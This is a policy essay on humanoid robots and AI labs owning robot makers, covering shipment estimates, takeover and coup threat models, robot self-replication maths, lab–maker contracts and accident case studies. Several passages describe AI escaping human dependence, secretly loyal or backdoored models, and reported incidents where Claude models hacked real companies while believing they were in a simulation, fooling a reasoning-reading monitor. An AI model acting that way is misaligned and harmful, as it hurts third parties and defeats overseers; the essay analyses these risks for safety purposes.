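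### How many robots there are

Nobody knows exactly how many humanoid robots companies are shipping. For the first half of 2026, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives two worldwide estimates, 19,100 and just over 22,000. The market researcher IDC counted nearly 25,000, according to Gasgoo's *AgiBot Leads Global Humanoid Robot Shipments With Over 8,600 Units in H1* (2026). *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) cites a Chinese industry report claiming more than 40,000 from China alone. IDC's total was 5.3 times the total a year earlier, so shipments were doubling about every five months.

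That pace may not last. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that makers built only about 16,000 humanoids in 2025, mostly for research or marketing. AgiBot, the largest maker in IDC's count, has more than 300 robots performing and giving tours at a theme park and 100 guiding shoppers in ASDA stores. Some of its robots, however, inspect tablets in a factory. IDC expects shipments to pass 750,000 by 2030, which would require only about one doubling a year.

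Tesla was building several hundred Optimus robots a week in August, according to a report in The Information summarised in Lambert's *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (2026). Tesla uses most of them for testing and collecting data. The few at work in its factories do specific tasks in supervised areas, and their hands are fragile. Musk expects large-scale production around the end of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla’s Optimus Could Reach Large-Scale Production Around Q4 2027, Musk Says* (2026).

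On these figures, perhaps 100,000 humanoids will exist by the end of 2026, or one for every 80,000 people. Other robots are far more common. Denain and Rivière put 2025 production at about 33 million wheeled robots and 16 million drones. Most of the wheeled robots are vacuum cleaners, and drones can hurt people but can't repair a power station.

### An AI system that no longer needs people

AI systems depend on people to run power stations, replace broken chips and deliver new ones. If a system escaped its developers' control, those people could stop working. AI Impacts, a research group, argues that an AI system that killed everyone today would probably doom itself, because nobody would be left to run the grid.

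The argument that robots could remove this protection has three premises. Training may produce a system that pursues a goal its developers never intended. The system may be able to get around digital controls, for example by copying itself to computers its developers can't reach. And robots may become able to do the physical work that now requires people. If all three happened, people could no longer stop the system by refusing to work for it.

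Robots matter only to the last premise, but that premise is important. According to The Sociable, a RAND study of extinction risk listed four things an AI system would need to wipe out humanity: the objective of doing so, access to important physical systems, the ability to deceive or persuade people, and the ability to survive without human maintainers.

Experts disagree widely about when that could happen. In Cotra and Lee's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluator METR thinks AI will more likely than not be able to sustain and expand itself without human labour within 10 years. The journalist Timothy B. Lee puts the chance of this happening within 20 years at under 10%, and his median guess is 50 years.

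Much of their disagreement is about whether robots are limited mainly by software or hardware. Cotra thinks it is mainly software, in which case a better model could make existing robots much more useful. Lee points to hardware problems with hands, batteries and repairs. A robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week isn't worth using, however good its software. He also doubts that AI systems would have the unwritten knowledge needed to run a chip factory.

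Google's robot model recently became able to close a toolbox lid after a single version update, which suggests that software was the obstacle. The fragile hands of Tesla's Optimus robot suggest that hardware is an obstacle too.

One weakness in the argument is that an AI system could pay, deceive or threaten people into working for it, which makes robots less important. Cotra and Lee discuss a society in which people wear cameras and earpieces and follow an AI system's instructions. Lee thinks this could be possible a decade or more before robots can replace people, although he hopes nobody would accept it. Refusing to work is also a weak safeguard if people don't realise anything is wrong.

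Integration could make a misaligned model, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, harder to stop. In an integrated firm, the lab's model might write the robots' software, schedule the factory and prepare the updates, so its changes could reach the fleet without any outside engineer seeing them. A separate robot maker could keep the power to approve updates and refuse a suspicious one. But a firm that controls its whole fleet can stop all its robots quickly, provided the stop command doesn't go through the model.

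Outsiders could also take over robots, whoever owns them. Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025), in *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, warn that millions of robots could be "a software update away" from serving a hostile state or an out-of-control AI system. In one of their scenarios, hijacked robots and vehicles carry explosives to oil tanks around the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach while driverless cars block the emergency services. They recommend building specialised robots where possible, requiring minimum levels of security and banning the most dangerous combinations of abilities. Specialised robots limit what a hijacker can do, since a robot arm bolted to a bench, for example, can't carry explosives to an oil tank.

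### A few people in command

The people giving orders to an AI system may be more dangerous than a system that disobeys. Even a dictator needs soldiers, police and officials, who can leak a plan or refuse to shoot protesters. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this restraint by doing those people's work. Forethought, the research group that published the report, considers leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials the most likely to attempt such a coup.

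Davidson and colleagues identify three sources of danger. Leaders could make an AI workforce loyal only to themselves. Someone could train a secret loyalty into a model that others believe to be neutral. Or a few people could have exclusive access to the most powerful systems for planning, hacking and designing weapons. The argument also depends on everyone else noticing too late or being too weak to respond.

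Hidden behaviour in models is technically possible. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to misbehave when they saw a trigger, and ordinary safety training failed to remove the behaviour. The experiment doesn't show that anyone has put a secret loyalty into a commercial model.

Davidson described three routes to power in an interview with Robert Wiblin (2025). Robots matter most to the one in which a private group builds its own armed force and controls it with AI. The other two use an existing army or an elected leader's powers, so they don't require owning a robot factory.

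Musk's remarks on Tesla's October 2025 earnings call are the best-known example of a lab's leader linking robots with personal power. After a question about Optimus, he said his biggest concern was that he might build an "enormous robot army" and then lose his position, according to Electrek (2025). He wanted "a strong influence" over that army but not control. *Elon Musk defends $1 trillion pay package* (Fore, 2025) reports that Musk thought a voting share of about 25 per cent would give him this influence while still letting shareholders fire him if he went "insane".

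The remarks show that Musk, the head of both a frontier lab and a robot maker, valued influence over the robots for its own sake, apart from the money. They are not evidence that he plans to use force. He was defending his pay plan, and by "army" he may have meant a very large number of robots.

No company today could come close to staging a coup with humanoid robots. The US armed forces have about 1.3 million people on active duty. Building one Optimus robot for each of them would take Tesla 50 years at 500 a week, or 15 months at the 20,000 a week that Tesla eventually wants to reach. Even then, being able to sort parts would not make the robots able to fight as soldiers, and the army could bomb the factory or cut off its electricity.

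SpaceX's satellites may give their owner more power than any humanoid robot does. Ukraine's army has relied on Starlink for communications since 2022, so SpaceX could have weakened that army by withholding service even before it bought xAI. This suggests that owning important machines can be dangerous even if the owner has no AI lab.

Integration makes a private force easier to build because one chief executive can give orders to the lab, the factory and the people who run the fleet. If the lab instead licensed its AI to a separate robot maker, the lab's leader would also need that company's managers to cooperate. An integrated firm still has employees who can refuse or go to the press, but they may see less of the work as AI does more of it. Binder (2026) writes in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that researchers at frontier labs have largely stopped writing their own code.

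Davidson and colleagues recommend auditing models for secret loyalties and giving several groups access to the strongest systems. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. This would help against both an integrated firm and a lab that licensed one secretly loyal model to every robot maker.

### Robots that build robots

If robots could build more robots, today's small numbers would be much less reassuring. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025), a self-described rough research note, outlines three stages. First, AI directs human workers and perhaps raises physical output tenfold. Next, robots replace the workers and run factories that make more robots. Finally, very small machines build things at nearly the fastest speed physics allows.

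Davidson and Hadshar estimate the speed of the second stage in two ways. One compares what factories produce with what they cost. In 2022, American manufacturers produced value equal to about half the worth of their buildings and equipment, so factories that only built more factories would take about two years to double. Better management by AI might cut this to a year or less.

Davidson and Hadshar's other estimate starts with a $100,000 humanoid that works day and night and does $240,000 of work a year, so it would pay for itself in five months. Building new factories, and doing so quickly, raises the doubling time to between one and two years. Savings on human engineers and managers then lower it to about a year. In an appendix, they more cautiously say the first doublings would probably take "a few years".

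Binder also calculated, using data on what American industries buy from one another, that a fully automated economy could double its output about once a year. This agrees with Davidson and Hadshar's estimate, but the two are not fully independent, since Davidson and Hadshar thank him for suggesting the factory method. Both estimates assume that machines can already do all the work.

Growth would then speed up as robots got cheaper. Davidson and Hadshar expect between one and five doublings before the growth rate doubles. The table is based on three doublings, starting with 100,000 robots and a doubling time of one year.

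| Years since the start | Number of robots | Time to double again |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 1 year |
| 3 | 800,000 | 6 months |
| 4.5 | 6.4 million | 3 months |
| 5.25 | 51 million | 6 or 7 weeks |
| 5.6 | 410 million | 3 weeks |
| 5.8 | 3.3 billion | 11 days |
| 5.9 | 26 billion | 6 days |

If each halving of the doubling time takes k doublings, and the first doubling takes d years, the whole process takes about

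T = k·d·(1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …) = 2kd

That is six years with k = 3 and d = 1, and 20 years with k = 5 and d = 2. The result depends heavily on k and d, which nobody has measured for robots that build robots.

The last rows of the table are hard to believe because they would require mines, power stations and chip factories to grow as fast as the robots. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that one slow-growing type of equipment could hold back everything else. For comparison, they note that the world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double.

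Ordinary shortages would appear much sooner. A humanoid needs reducers, the gears that let a small motor lift a heavy limb. Denain and Rivière estimate that current world output of some types would be enough for only 500,000 humanoids a year. If demand surged at the end of 2027, they think makers could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030, but would need unusual luck to exceed 15 million. They leave out robots building robots, which they expect to matter only after many capable robots are at work.

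Fast growth could turn a small lead into overwhelming power. Davidson and Hadshar warn that the leading country could gain a decisive military advantage, and that a misaligned AI system could take over sooner if it controlled the new factories. An integrated firm might be able to start this growth privately by using its robots to build more robots instead of selling them. Customers would then have no chance to examine the robots or refuse to buy them.

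But a firm can't do this alone while it buys gears, chips and metal from other companies. Its suppliers would see the orders and could refuse them. Lambert reports that Tesla's suppliers are already struggling to maintain quality as production grows. A firm would have to own much more than a lab and a robot factory before it could grow without outside help.

### When a model thinks the world is a simulation

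These arguments are mostly about future systems, but tests of current models provide some evidence. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents, disclosed between July and September, in which Claude models broke into other organisations' computers during tests. In each test, the model had to find a hidden piece of information by hacking a fictional target. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the model connected to the internet.

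In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used a password or key that one of them leaked to get into a security company's database. It kept writing that it was in a simulation despite strong evidence that it wasn't. When researchers reran parts of the test with clearer signs that the internet was real, it usually carried on, and it stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable.

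The other models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it had permission to attack. An internal research model tested whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a complete copy. It stopped when it discovered its mistake, but in most reruns it continued the attack.

Anthropic suggests that models may tend to assume they are in a simulation because so much of their training takes place in one. Robot makers also train their machines in simulation. A planning model that made the same assumption might conclude that a person in front of the robot wasn't real. This would most likely happen in a laboratory, if an engineer told the model it was controlling a simulated arm while it was connected to a real one.

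The comparison has limits. Claude had instructions to attack, and Anthropic had turned off the safeguards that normally block hacking. Nobody tells a household robot that its kitchen is simulated. Many movement models turn camera images into movements without reasoning in words about whether the world is real. If their training penalised hitting simulated people, they should avoid hitting real people too. The danger is greater with the general-purpose models that plan a robot's actions, especially if their training rewarded finishing a task and ignored simulated harm.

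The incidents also support only part of the case for catastrophe. The models did their assigned tasks recklessly, but Anthropic found no sign that they pursued goals of their own, worked together or hid what they had done. In a later simulated version of the worst incident, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. Those rates may be too high because the test was designed to provoke bad behaviour.

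An AI monitor flagged about half of Mythos 5's actions when it could not read the model's reasoning, but only about 1% when it could, because the reasoning led it to conclude that nothing was real. A robot's safety monitor should therefore judge the robot's actions from its own sensors rather than from the planner's explanation.

Anthropic blamed the mistake on a misunderstanding with the outside company that built the tests, so dividing the work between two companies was part of the problem. An integrated firm would avoid that particular confusion, but it might move models between simulators and real robots more often, giving its engineers more chances to connect a model to the wrong one.

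### Whether owning the machines makes the difference

The most dangerous uses of AI may not need robots. The Claude incidents happened entirely through software. A misaligned system or a terrorist with a capable model could attack a power grid over the internet or get help making a biological weapon. Extinction would be hard to cause, as a RAND researcher argues in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, but a disaster far short of extinction could still kill millions of people. If software-only attacks become possible first, restricting who may own a robot factory would do little to prevent them.

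Robots are also easy to stop while people control the electricity. Lee imagines a prototype that needs repair after a few days and runs for an hour or two on each charge, so it would stop within hours if people stopped charging it. This protection will weaken as batteries improve, and it would disappear if robots ran the power stations.

A lab can put its model into more machines by licensing it than by owning a robot maker. AgiBot and Unitree together make about three-quarters of the world's humanoids, according to ChinaTechNews, and no frontier lab is known to control either. A lab that licensed one model to both could reach far more humanoids than Tesla has built. The makers could still refuse an update or disconnect the model, but only if they kept enough engineers to recognise the danger and their robots could work safely without the lab.

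## What do contracts between labs and makers protect, and where do they fail?

A contract between a lab and a robot maker works best for events that both companies foresaw, such as a price rise or a request to use the robot in a hospital, and worst for events it doesn't mention. A model that changes every few months causes many of these unforeseen events. Google's standard terms for its robot models protect Google much better than the maker, and they include no commitments to people near the robot. Common ownership would close some of these gaps, but it would also remove an outside company with the power to refuse.

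### Why contracts have gaps

No contract can list everything that might happen to a robot over five years. *The costs and benefits of ownership* (Grossman and Hart, 1986) uses this limit of contracts to explain why companies buy one another. It separates specific rights, which a contract lists, from residual rights, which cover everything the contract leaves out. In its theory, owning something means holding the residual rights over it. For example, if a lease doesn't mention solar panels, the landlord decides whether the roof gets any.

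Suppose a licence covers the price of a model and the tasks a robot may do with it, but not what happens if the model starts mistaking mirrors for doorways. If the model runs on the lab's servers, the lab decides whether to repair it, replace it or leave it as it is, but if the maker has a copy on the robot, the maker decides whether the robot keeps working. So where the companies store the model settles some of the same questions as ownership.

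A company can get all the residual rights by buying the other company. Grossman and Hart argue that this has a cost, because managers who lose control become less productive. A simple version of the argument starts with a maker that could build a $4 million test hall and save $6 million the next time the model changes. The two companies together would gain $2 million. But the lab can withdraw the old version whenever it likes, so the maker expects to give up half the saving in the next price negotiation. It would get back $3 million for the $4 million it spent, so it doesn't build the hall. In general, if an investment costs c and brings a gain g, and the other side can claim half of that gain, a company invests only if

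g/2 > c

The two companies together would profit whenever g > c, so they miss some worthwhile investments.

If the maker had the right to keep the old version running, it could keep the whole $6 million and would build the hall. The lab would then have less reason to spend on making new versions behave like old ones, because the maker could claim half of the gain. By this reasoning, one company should buy another only if control improves the buyer's work more than the loss of control harms the seller's.

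The theory is about how two companies divide profits. A passer-by takes no part in that bargain, so the best arrangement for both companies could still endanger the passer-by. The theory also leaves out trust. Companies that expect to work together for many years often treat each other better than their contract requires, although a partnership can end quickly, as OpenAI's with Figure did after about a year.

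### Who pays to test the robot again?

A lab can withdraw a version of a model after a maker has tested and approved its robot with that version. Google has already withdrawn two versions of its planning model for robots. It shut down version 1.5 on April 30, 2026, 16 days after announcing the date, according to its change log (Google, 2026). Users of version 1.6 got 32 days' notice.

Both versions were previews, which developers know may not last long. Google gave 103 days' notice before shutting down Gemini 2.0 Flash, an ordinary model. But users of version 1.5 had less time to replace the model than the 30 days' notice Google normally gives of a price change under its terms.

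The maker pays for the new test. Google offers no warranty for its robot models, and customers agree to operate their hardware "completely at [their] own risk".

An example with invented prices shows how this affects the maker's choices. A maker has 1,000 robots working with the approved version and uses 1,000 new ones to run the 150-day test described earlier on the next version. Each test robot costs $2 an hour to supervise and repair, so the 3 million hours required cost $6 million. After 32 days, when the test has covered 640,000 hours, or 21% of the total, the lab shuts down the old version.

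The maker could leave its 1,000 working robots idle for the remaining 118 days, losing $11.8 million if each earns $100 a day. The lab could instead keep the old version running during that time at a cost of $1 million. If the contract doesn't cover this, the lab can ask for any price between $1 million and $11.8 million. Splitting the difference gives $6.4 million. The maker could also abandon the test and install the new version immediately.

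| Choice after 32 days | Cost to the maker | Cost to both together | Hours tested before use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence: leave the robots idle | $17.8 million | $17.8 million | 3 million |
| Licence: buy more time from the lab | $12.4 million | $7 million | 3 million |
| Licence: switch at once | $1.3 million | $1.3 million | 640,000 |
| Common owner: keep the old version | One owner pays | $7 million | 3 million |
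| Common owner: switch at once | One owner pays | $1.3 million | 640,000 |

One advantage of integration is that common ownership makes the careful choice cheaper. A single owner can finish the test for $7 million without bargaining, while an independent maker has to spend at least $12.4 million.

But switching at once is cheapest whether the lab and the robot maker are separate companies or share an owner. A common owner would still save $5.7 million by cutting the test short, and the same executive could order the lab to withdraw the old version and the robot division to accept the new one. The owner might also want to use the lab's computers for something more profitable than running an old robot model. Fear of an accident may keep the owner from cutting the test short, but the prices alone would not.

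A lab can also withdraw a model without the maker noticing. According to Google Cloud, a request to a retired model normally returns an error. But on October 8, 2026, Google announced that it was automatically sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash, which had been generally available for only 56 days, to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Neither is a robot model. Such a substitution is convenient for an office chatbot, but an error is probably safer for a robot, because the robot can stop if it receives no plan but will keep working if it receives plans from an untested model.

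Labs can keep old models running for customers who depend on them. In September 2026, Google restricted its Gemini 2.5 models to developers who had already used them, and said it would keep the models available until further notice. A contract could give robot makers similar access, but with a fixed end date.

### The case for keeping the companies separate

A separate maker has reason to examine the lab's model carefully, because its own reputation is at stake. Google needs makers to do this, because it hasn't tested its models on every kind of robot. But Google forbids customers to reverse-engineer its models or extract their parameters, the numbers that determine how they behave. So a maker that counts its robot's mistakes over a thousand runs still can't examine the model's internals to find out why they happen.

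Google also forbids customers from bypassing the safety features that block harmful content. A good tester would try to trick the robot into doing something dangerous, and succeeding might break this rule. Google could solve the problem by explicitly allowing such tests.

A maker's right to refuse a model is strongest before it sells any robots. If the model runs on the lab's servers, the maker can later refuse a new version only until the lab retires the old one. After that, it must accept the new version or give up the model, and thousands of its customers may have robots that no longer work properly. A maker that stores the model on its robots is in a stronger position if its licence lets it keep using that copy.

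The lab can also stop supplying a maker. Google's general terms for developers allow it to suspend a customer without notice if it reasonably believes the customer has broken the rules. An independent lab that did this would lose one customer, whereas a lab that shares an owner with the maker would be shutting down part of its own group. This is probably the best argument for keeping labs and makers separate, but it holds only if the lab finds out that a customer is careless.

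Google stores paying customers' prompts and the model's responses for a limited time, solely to enforce its prohibited-use policy and meet legal requirements. It also collects technical records, such as software errors and blocks by safety filters. Google could not tell from those records that a maker had skipped its force tests. Suspending the maker's access to the model could also create a new danger if its robots were carrying something heavy at the time.

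Google's limits on use are broad. Besides healthcare and transportation, Google rules out areas where safety procedures are vital and a malfunction could foreseeably cause death, injury or property damage. Read literally, this rule might exclude a humanoid robot carrying boxes through a busy warehouse. Google also bars customers from building the model into a service that people under 18 are likely to use, so a household robot that takes requests from children would seem to break the terms.

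Mercedes-Benz and Apptronik presumably had a negotiated contract for their factory trial. For makers without one, a ban this broad gives little guidance about which uses are safe, though it may help Google after an accident. Another of Google's rules would protect people more directly. It prohibits customers from automatically bypassing a request for human confirmation when they use Google's agentic services, in which a model carries out tasks by itself.

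### Evidence from airlines and fishing boats

The most relevant statistical evidence on ownership comes from airlines. Large American airlines sell tickets for short flights operated by regional carriers, some of which they own and others they hire under contract. In *Does Vertical Integration Affect Firm Performance?* (2010), Silke Forbes and Mara Lederman compared the large airlines' own flights from the same airport on the same day. Airlines that owned the regional carrier they used there had shorter delays and fewer cancellations than airlines that used an independent one. The advantage was larger in bad weather and when airports were crowded.

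Incomplete contracts are a good explanation. If fog halves the number of planes that can land, a large airline would rather delay a 50-seat regional plane than a full jet whose passengers have connections. It can order a carrier it owns to wait, but an independent carrier has less reason to give up its place, and no contract can list in advance which flight should wait on every foggy morning.

This suggests that an integrated firm would also react faster to an unexpected fault in a model, perhaps by moving its best engineers to the problem overnight. But Forbes and Lederman measured delays, which don't show whether an airline is safe. They measured only the large airlines' flights, so some of the improvement may have come from making regional passengers wait longer. Airlines that choose to own their partners may also be better run in other ways.

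*Vertical Integration, Supplier Behavior, and Quality Upgrading among Exporters* (Hansman et al., 2020) examines how owning fishing boats affected quality at Peruvian fishmeal factories. Independent boats had a reason to catch as much as possible, but the factories needed fresh fish to make the best fishmeal. Boats did more to preserve the quality of the fish when a factory owned them. Factories also produced a larger share of high-quality fishmeal when the weather and the supply of boats led them to use more of their own boats.

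A lab that charges for each request resembles an independent boat, because it earns more from heavy use than from careful use. Common ownership might therefore help with safety, which is also hard to specify in a contract. The comparison is weaker for rare accidents, because a factory can check the quality of its fishmeal soon after the boats land, while a robot maker may need years to discover that a model was dangerous.

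### Uber and Volvo

On March 18, 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber was using to test its driving software killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Volvo had fitted the car with automatic emergency braking that could detect pedestrians, but the braking system switched off whenever Uber's software was driving.

According to NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the federal accident investigation, Volvo had enabled Uber to design the car this way, and both companies gave the same two technical reasons for this. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, so each system was likely to misread the other's signals. The brakes also had no way to prioritize one command over the other if both systems sent one.

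Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the woman walked. Its own system would have started braking 1.4 seconds before the impact and avoided her in 17 of the 20. In the other three, the car would have hit her at less than 10 miles an hour, compared with 39 in the real crash. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, and Volvo had an obvious interest in the result. The car had approached at 45 miles an hour, slightly above the maximum of 43 that Volvo's pedestrian detection was designed to handle.

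Uber's software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber had designed the software not to brake hard if a crash was already unavoidable, and relied on the person in the driver's seat to take over. That person was looking down, and her phone was streaming a television show. Uber had also stopped putting a second person in its test cars a few months before the crash.

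The NTSB found that the main cause was the operator's failure to watch the road, and that Uber's poor safety culture contributed. Its statement of probable cause does not mention Volvo. The NTSB also found that Uber had removed a layer of protection by switching off Volvo's braking without fully replacing it.

Nine months after the crash, Uber resumed testing with both systems active. It had changed the frequency of its radars and worked with Volvo on rules for which braking command takes priority. The incompatibility was therefore real but fixable, and before the crash the two companies had put the car on public roads without fixing it.

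A common owner could have ordered both engineering teams to solve the problem earlier. But Uber could also have changed its radars without owning Volvo, and GM's ownership of Cruise did not prevent the dragging accident in San Francisco. The Uber crash is also evidence against separation because Volvo, the kind of second company that is supposed to provide a check, knew its safety system would be off and went along with the design.

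Uber's software was a specialised driving system, so the crash provides no evidence about how a general-purpose model behaves. But the problem of conflicting commands applies directly to robots. If a lab's planner commands a humanoid to keep walking and the maker's safety system commands it to stop, the companies must have agreed beforehand which command takes priority. Always stopping is too simple a rule, because a humanoid halfway down a flight of stairs may need to finish its step.

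### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both, a faulty sensor reading repeatedly activated software called MCAS, which pushed the plane's nose down. Boeing had allowed MCAS to rely on a single sensor and had not told pilots it existed.

Boeing already had evidence of the danger. In 2012 one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted activation in a simulator and called the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds. Four Boeing employees authorized to act for the Federal Aviation Administration knew about the test, but the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* (2020) found no evidence that any of them told the agency. The committee's Democratic staff wrote it, so it is one party's account, but they drew on an estimated 600,000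 pages of records.

According to the House Transportation Committee, the FAA offices responsible for approving systems such as MCAS also communicated poorly, so their staff made decisions without all the facts. A supplier also contributed to the first crash. Indonesian investigators found that a Florida repair shop had miscalibrated the sensor, and nobody caught the error before the plane flew again.

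The airlines were separate companies with their own pilots and reputations, and any of them could have refused the plane, but they couldn't object to software they didn't know about. A robot maker would be in the same position if a lab sent it a new software version without explaining what had changed.

A contract added to the pressure on Boeing to say little about MCAS. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if the MAX required simulator training for the airline's pilots. In 2013 Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might mean more certification work and pilot training. A lab that guaranteed customers that a new version would need no new tests would have a similar reason to play down the changes.

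The Boeing case is also a warning about relying on a safety team inside an integrated firm. The House Transportation Committee obtained a 2016 survey of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA. Of those who answered, 39% had felt undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Boeing also cut 2,000 hours from the tests that check whether changes to a plane's electronics have broken existing functions. An integrated AI firm would face the same temptation to cut testing whenever it updated a model.

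This doesn't show that splitting up Boeing would have prevented the crashes. Airbus also designs and builds its own airliners, and its competing A320neo had no comparable disaster. MCAS was conventional software, and its engineers could trace exactly why it pushed the nose down. With a neural network, even an honest lab may be unable to tell its customers everything a new version will do differently.

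### Which terms would help

Six kinds of contract term could prevent many of these failures. The last column describes Google's standard terms and its practice so far. Partners with negotiated contracts may get better terms.

| Term | What it helps prevent | Google's standard position |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of changes | Robots switching to a version before the maker has tested it | No set period for robot models; 16 and 32 days in practice |
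| Fixed versions | A lab silently replacing the version that the maker approved | Google can retire a version |
| Incident sharing | One maker repeating another's accident | No duty to warn other makers |
| Audit rights | Either company hiding poor tests | Google can monitor use; customers can't inspect the model |
| Limits on use | A robot working in conditions where nobody has tested it | A broad ban on safety-critical uses |
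| A right to stop | Robots running with a known fault while the companies argue | Google can suspend access; customers can stop using the model |

A useful notice period would be at least as long as the maker's test. The lab could also deposit a copy of the approved version with a third company, which would release it to the maker if the lab withdrew the version early or went out of business. Software companies have long used this arrangement, called escrow, for ordinary programs. Escrow is harder with a large model because the maker would also need computers powerful enough to run it.

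If nobody may change a version for 150 days, its faults also remain for 150 days, which is a serious drawback. The contract should therefore let the lab withdraw a dangerous version immediately, after which the robots would stop or do only simple work that doesn't need the model. But if the lab wants to retire a safe version to free up its computers, it should give full notice or pay for the new test.

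Contracts should set a deadline for sharing incidents and define which incidents count. "Any contact that injures a person, and any failure to stop when told to" is much clearer than "serious incidents," which leaves room for argument. Each company should have the right to audit the other, so that the lab can see the maker's test records and the maker can see what the lab changed and which test results got worse. A right to stop is worth little if using it means paying a penalty for late deliveries, so the contract should waive that penalty when a company stops its robots in good faith.

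A small start-up has little chance of getting such terms from a company the size of Google, while a carmaker with many factories might. Even a strong contract binds only the companies that sign it, and liability law determines how far a disclaimer limits an injured bystander's claim. An integrated firm could adopt the same terms as internal rules, but its chief executive could waive them alone, whereas a lab would need the maker's consent to waive the terms of a licence.

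## Who can stop a release, and who answers for harm?

No US federal agency has to approve a new driving system or robot before a company deploys it around people. Regulators usually act afterwards, through recalls and fines, and injured people can sue. So the main check before release is someone at the company or its supplier who can refuse to go ahead, and common ownership tends to leave fewer such people. The European Union requires more checks before a sale, and its new liability rules make it easier to sue a lab over an injury its model helped cause.

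### Who can refuse inside the firm

Shareholders' votes determine who can dismiss the executive who approves software releases. At SpaceX, which owns xAI, nobody can dismiss Elon Musk without his consent. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) projected that he would hold 82.4% of the votes after the company went public in June. To Vima reported 83.8%, probably from an earlier version of the filing. Musk owns about 42% of the shares, but most of his carry ten votes each, while the shares the public bought carry one.

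Fortune (2026) reported that only holders of the ten-vote shares can remove Musk as chief executive, chairman or director, and he controls that vote. Lucian Bebchuk, a professor at Harvard Law School, told Wang and Binnie that the arrangement is uncommon because boards usually decide whether to remove a chief executive. If xAI's safety staff thought a version of Grok wasn't ready to release and Musk disagreed, nobody else at the company could make him hold it back.

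Musk has about 20% of the votes at Tesla, by Webull's estimate, so other shareholders could outvote him. He has asked for about 25%, a share meant to be small enough that they could still overrule him. By that standard, he has far too much control of SpaceX.

Musk's pay plan at Tesla also links his voting power to robot deliveries. According to Tesla's amended annual report, the award consists of 12 blocks of shares, each worth roughly one percentage point of ownership. Musk can vote with a block as soon as he earns it, but he must stay for years before he owns the shares outright. To earn the first block, he has to raise Tesla's market value to $2 trillion and meet any one of 12 other targets. One of those targets is delivering a million robots, so shipping robots sooner could bring him more control as well as more money.

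Voting power is also concentrated at Alphabet, where Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold a little over half the votes, but they leave the taxi service to Waymo's own chief executives. Among labs that plan to build robots, OpenAI has the most explicit arrangement for stopping a release. An October 2025 agreement with Delaware's attorney general lets a safety committee of the non-profit that controls OpenAI halt the release of a model or AI system. That power should extend to a humanoid robot, though nobody has tested it on one.

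| Company | Who approves a release | Who could overrule them |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX, for Grok | Musk and his managers | Nobody inside the company |
| Tesla, for cars and Optimus | Musk and his managers | The board, if most shareholders support it |
| Alphabet, for Waymo's taxis | Waymo's chief executives | Alphabet's management and board |
| OpenAI, for its planned humanoid | OpenAI's management | The non-profit's safety committee |
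| A robot maker that licenses Gemini | The maker for its robots, Google for the model | Either company can withhold its own part |

A separate robot or vehicle maker can refuse a release even when the lab's chief executive is determined to go ahead, though the maker usually knows much less about the model than the lab does.

### Safety frameworks and outside evaluators

Frontier labs publish frameworks describing which dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. OpenAI's April 2025 version tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. Google DeepMind's September 2025 version adds harmful manipulation and models that might resist human control. xAI's August 2025 version mainly covers weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. None of the three has a category for a model that moves a machine dangerously.

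The omission is understandable, because the frameworks are about very large-scale harm and a robot crushing someone's hand is an ordinary industrial accident. Google DeepMind handles physical injury separately, through its robot benchmarks and model cards, but neither sets an injury rate at which the lab promises to stop a release. The frameworks also leave out a fault that makes thousands of robots fail at once, which could be a disaster even without a weapon or a model that resists human control.

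Labs have begun to give outside evaluators internal access. In October 2026 Anthropic announced, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that six people from the evaluator METR had access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays in publication.

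As far as is publicly known, none of these evaluators can block a release, and none has a remit to test robots. They specialise in what models can do by themselves, whether models deceive people, and how models work internally. That work could still help with a general-purpose model that also runs robots. If an evaluator found that such a model hides its mistakes, the finding would matter for every machine that uses it. Someone else would still have to test the robot's physical behaviour, such as how hard it grips. Neither announcement covers Tesla or xAI, which together have the most machines in use.

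### The Cybercab query

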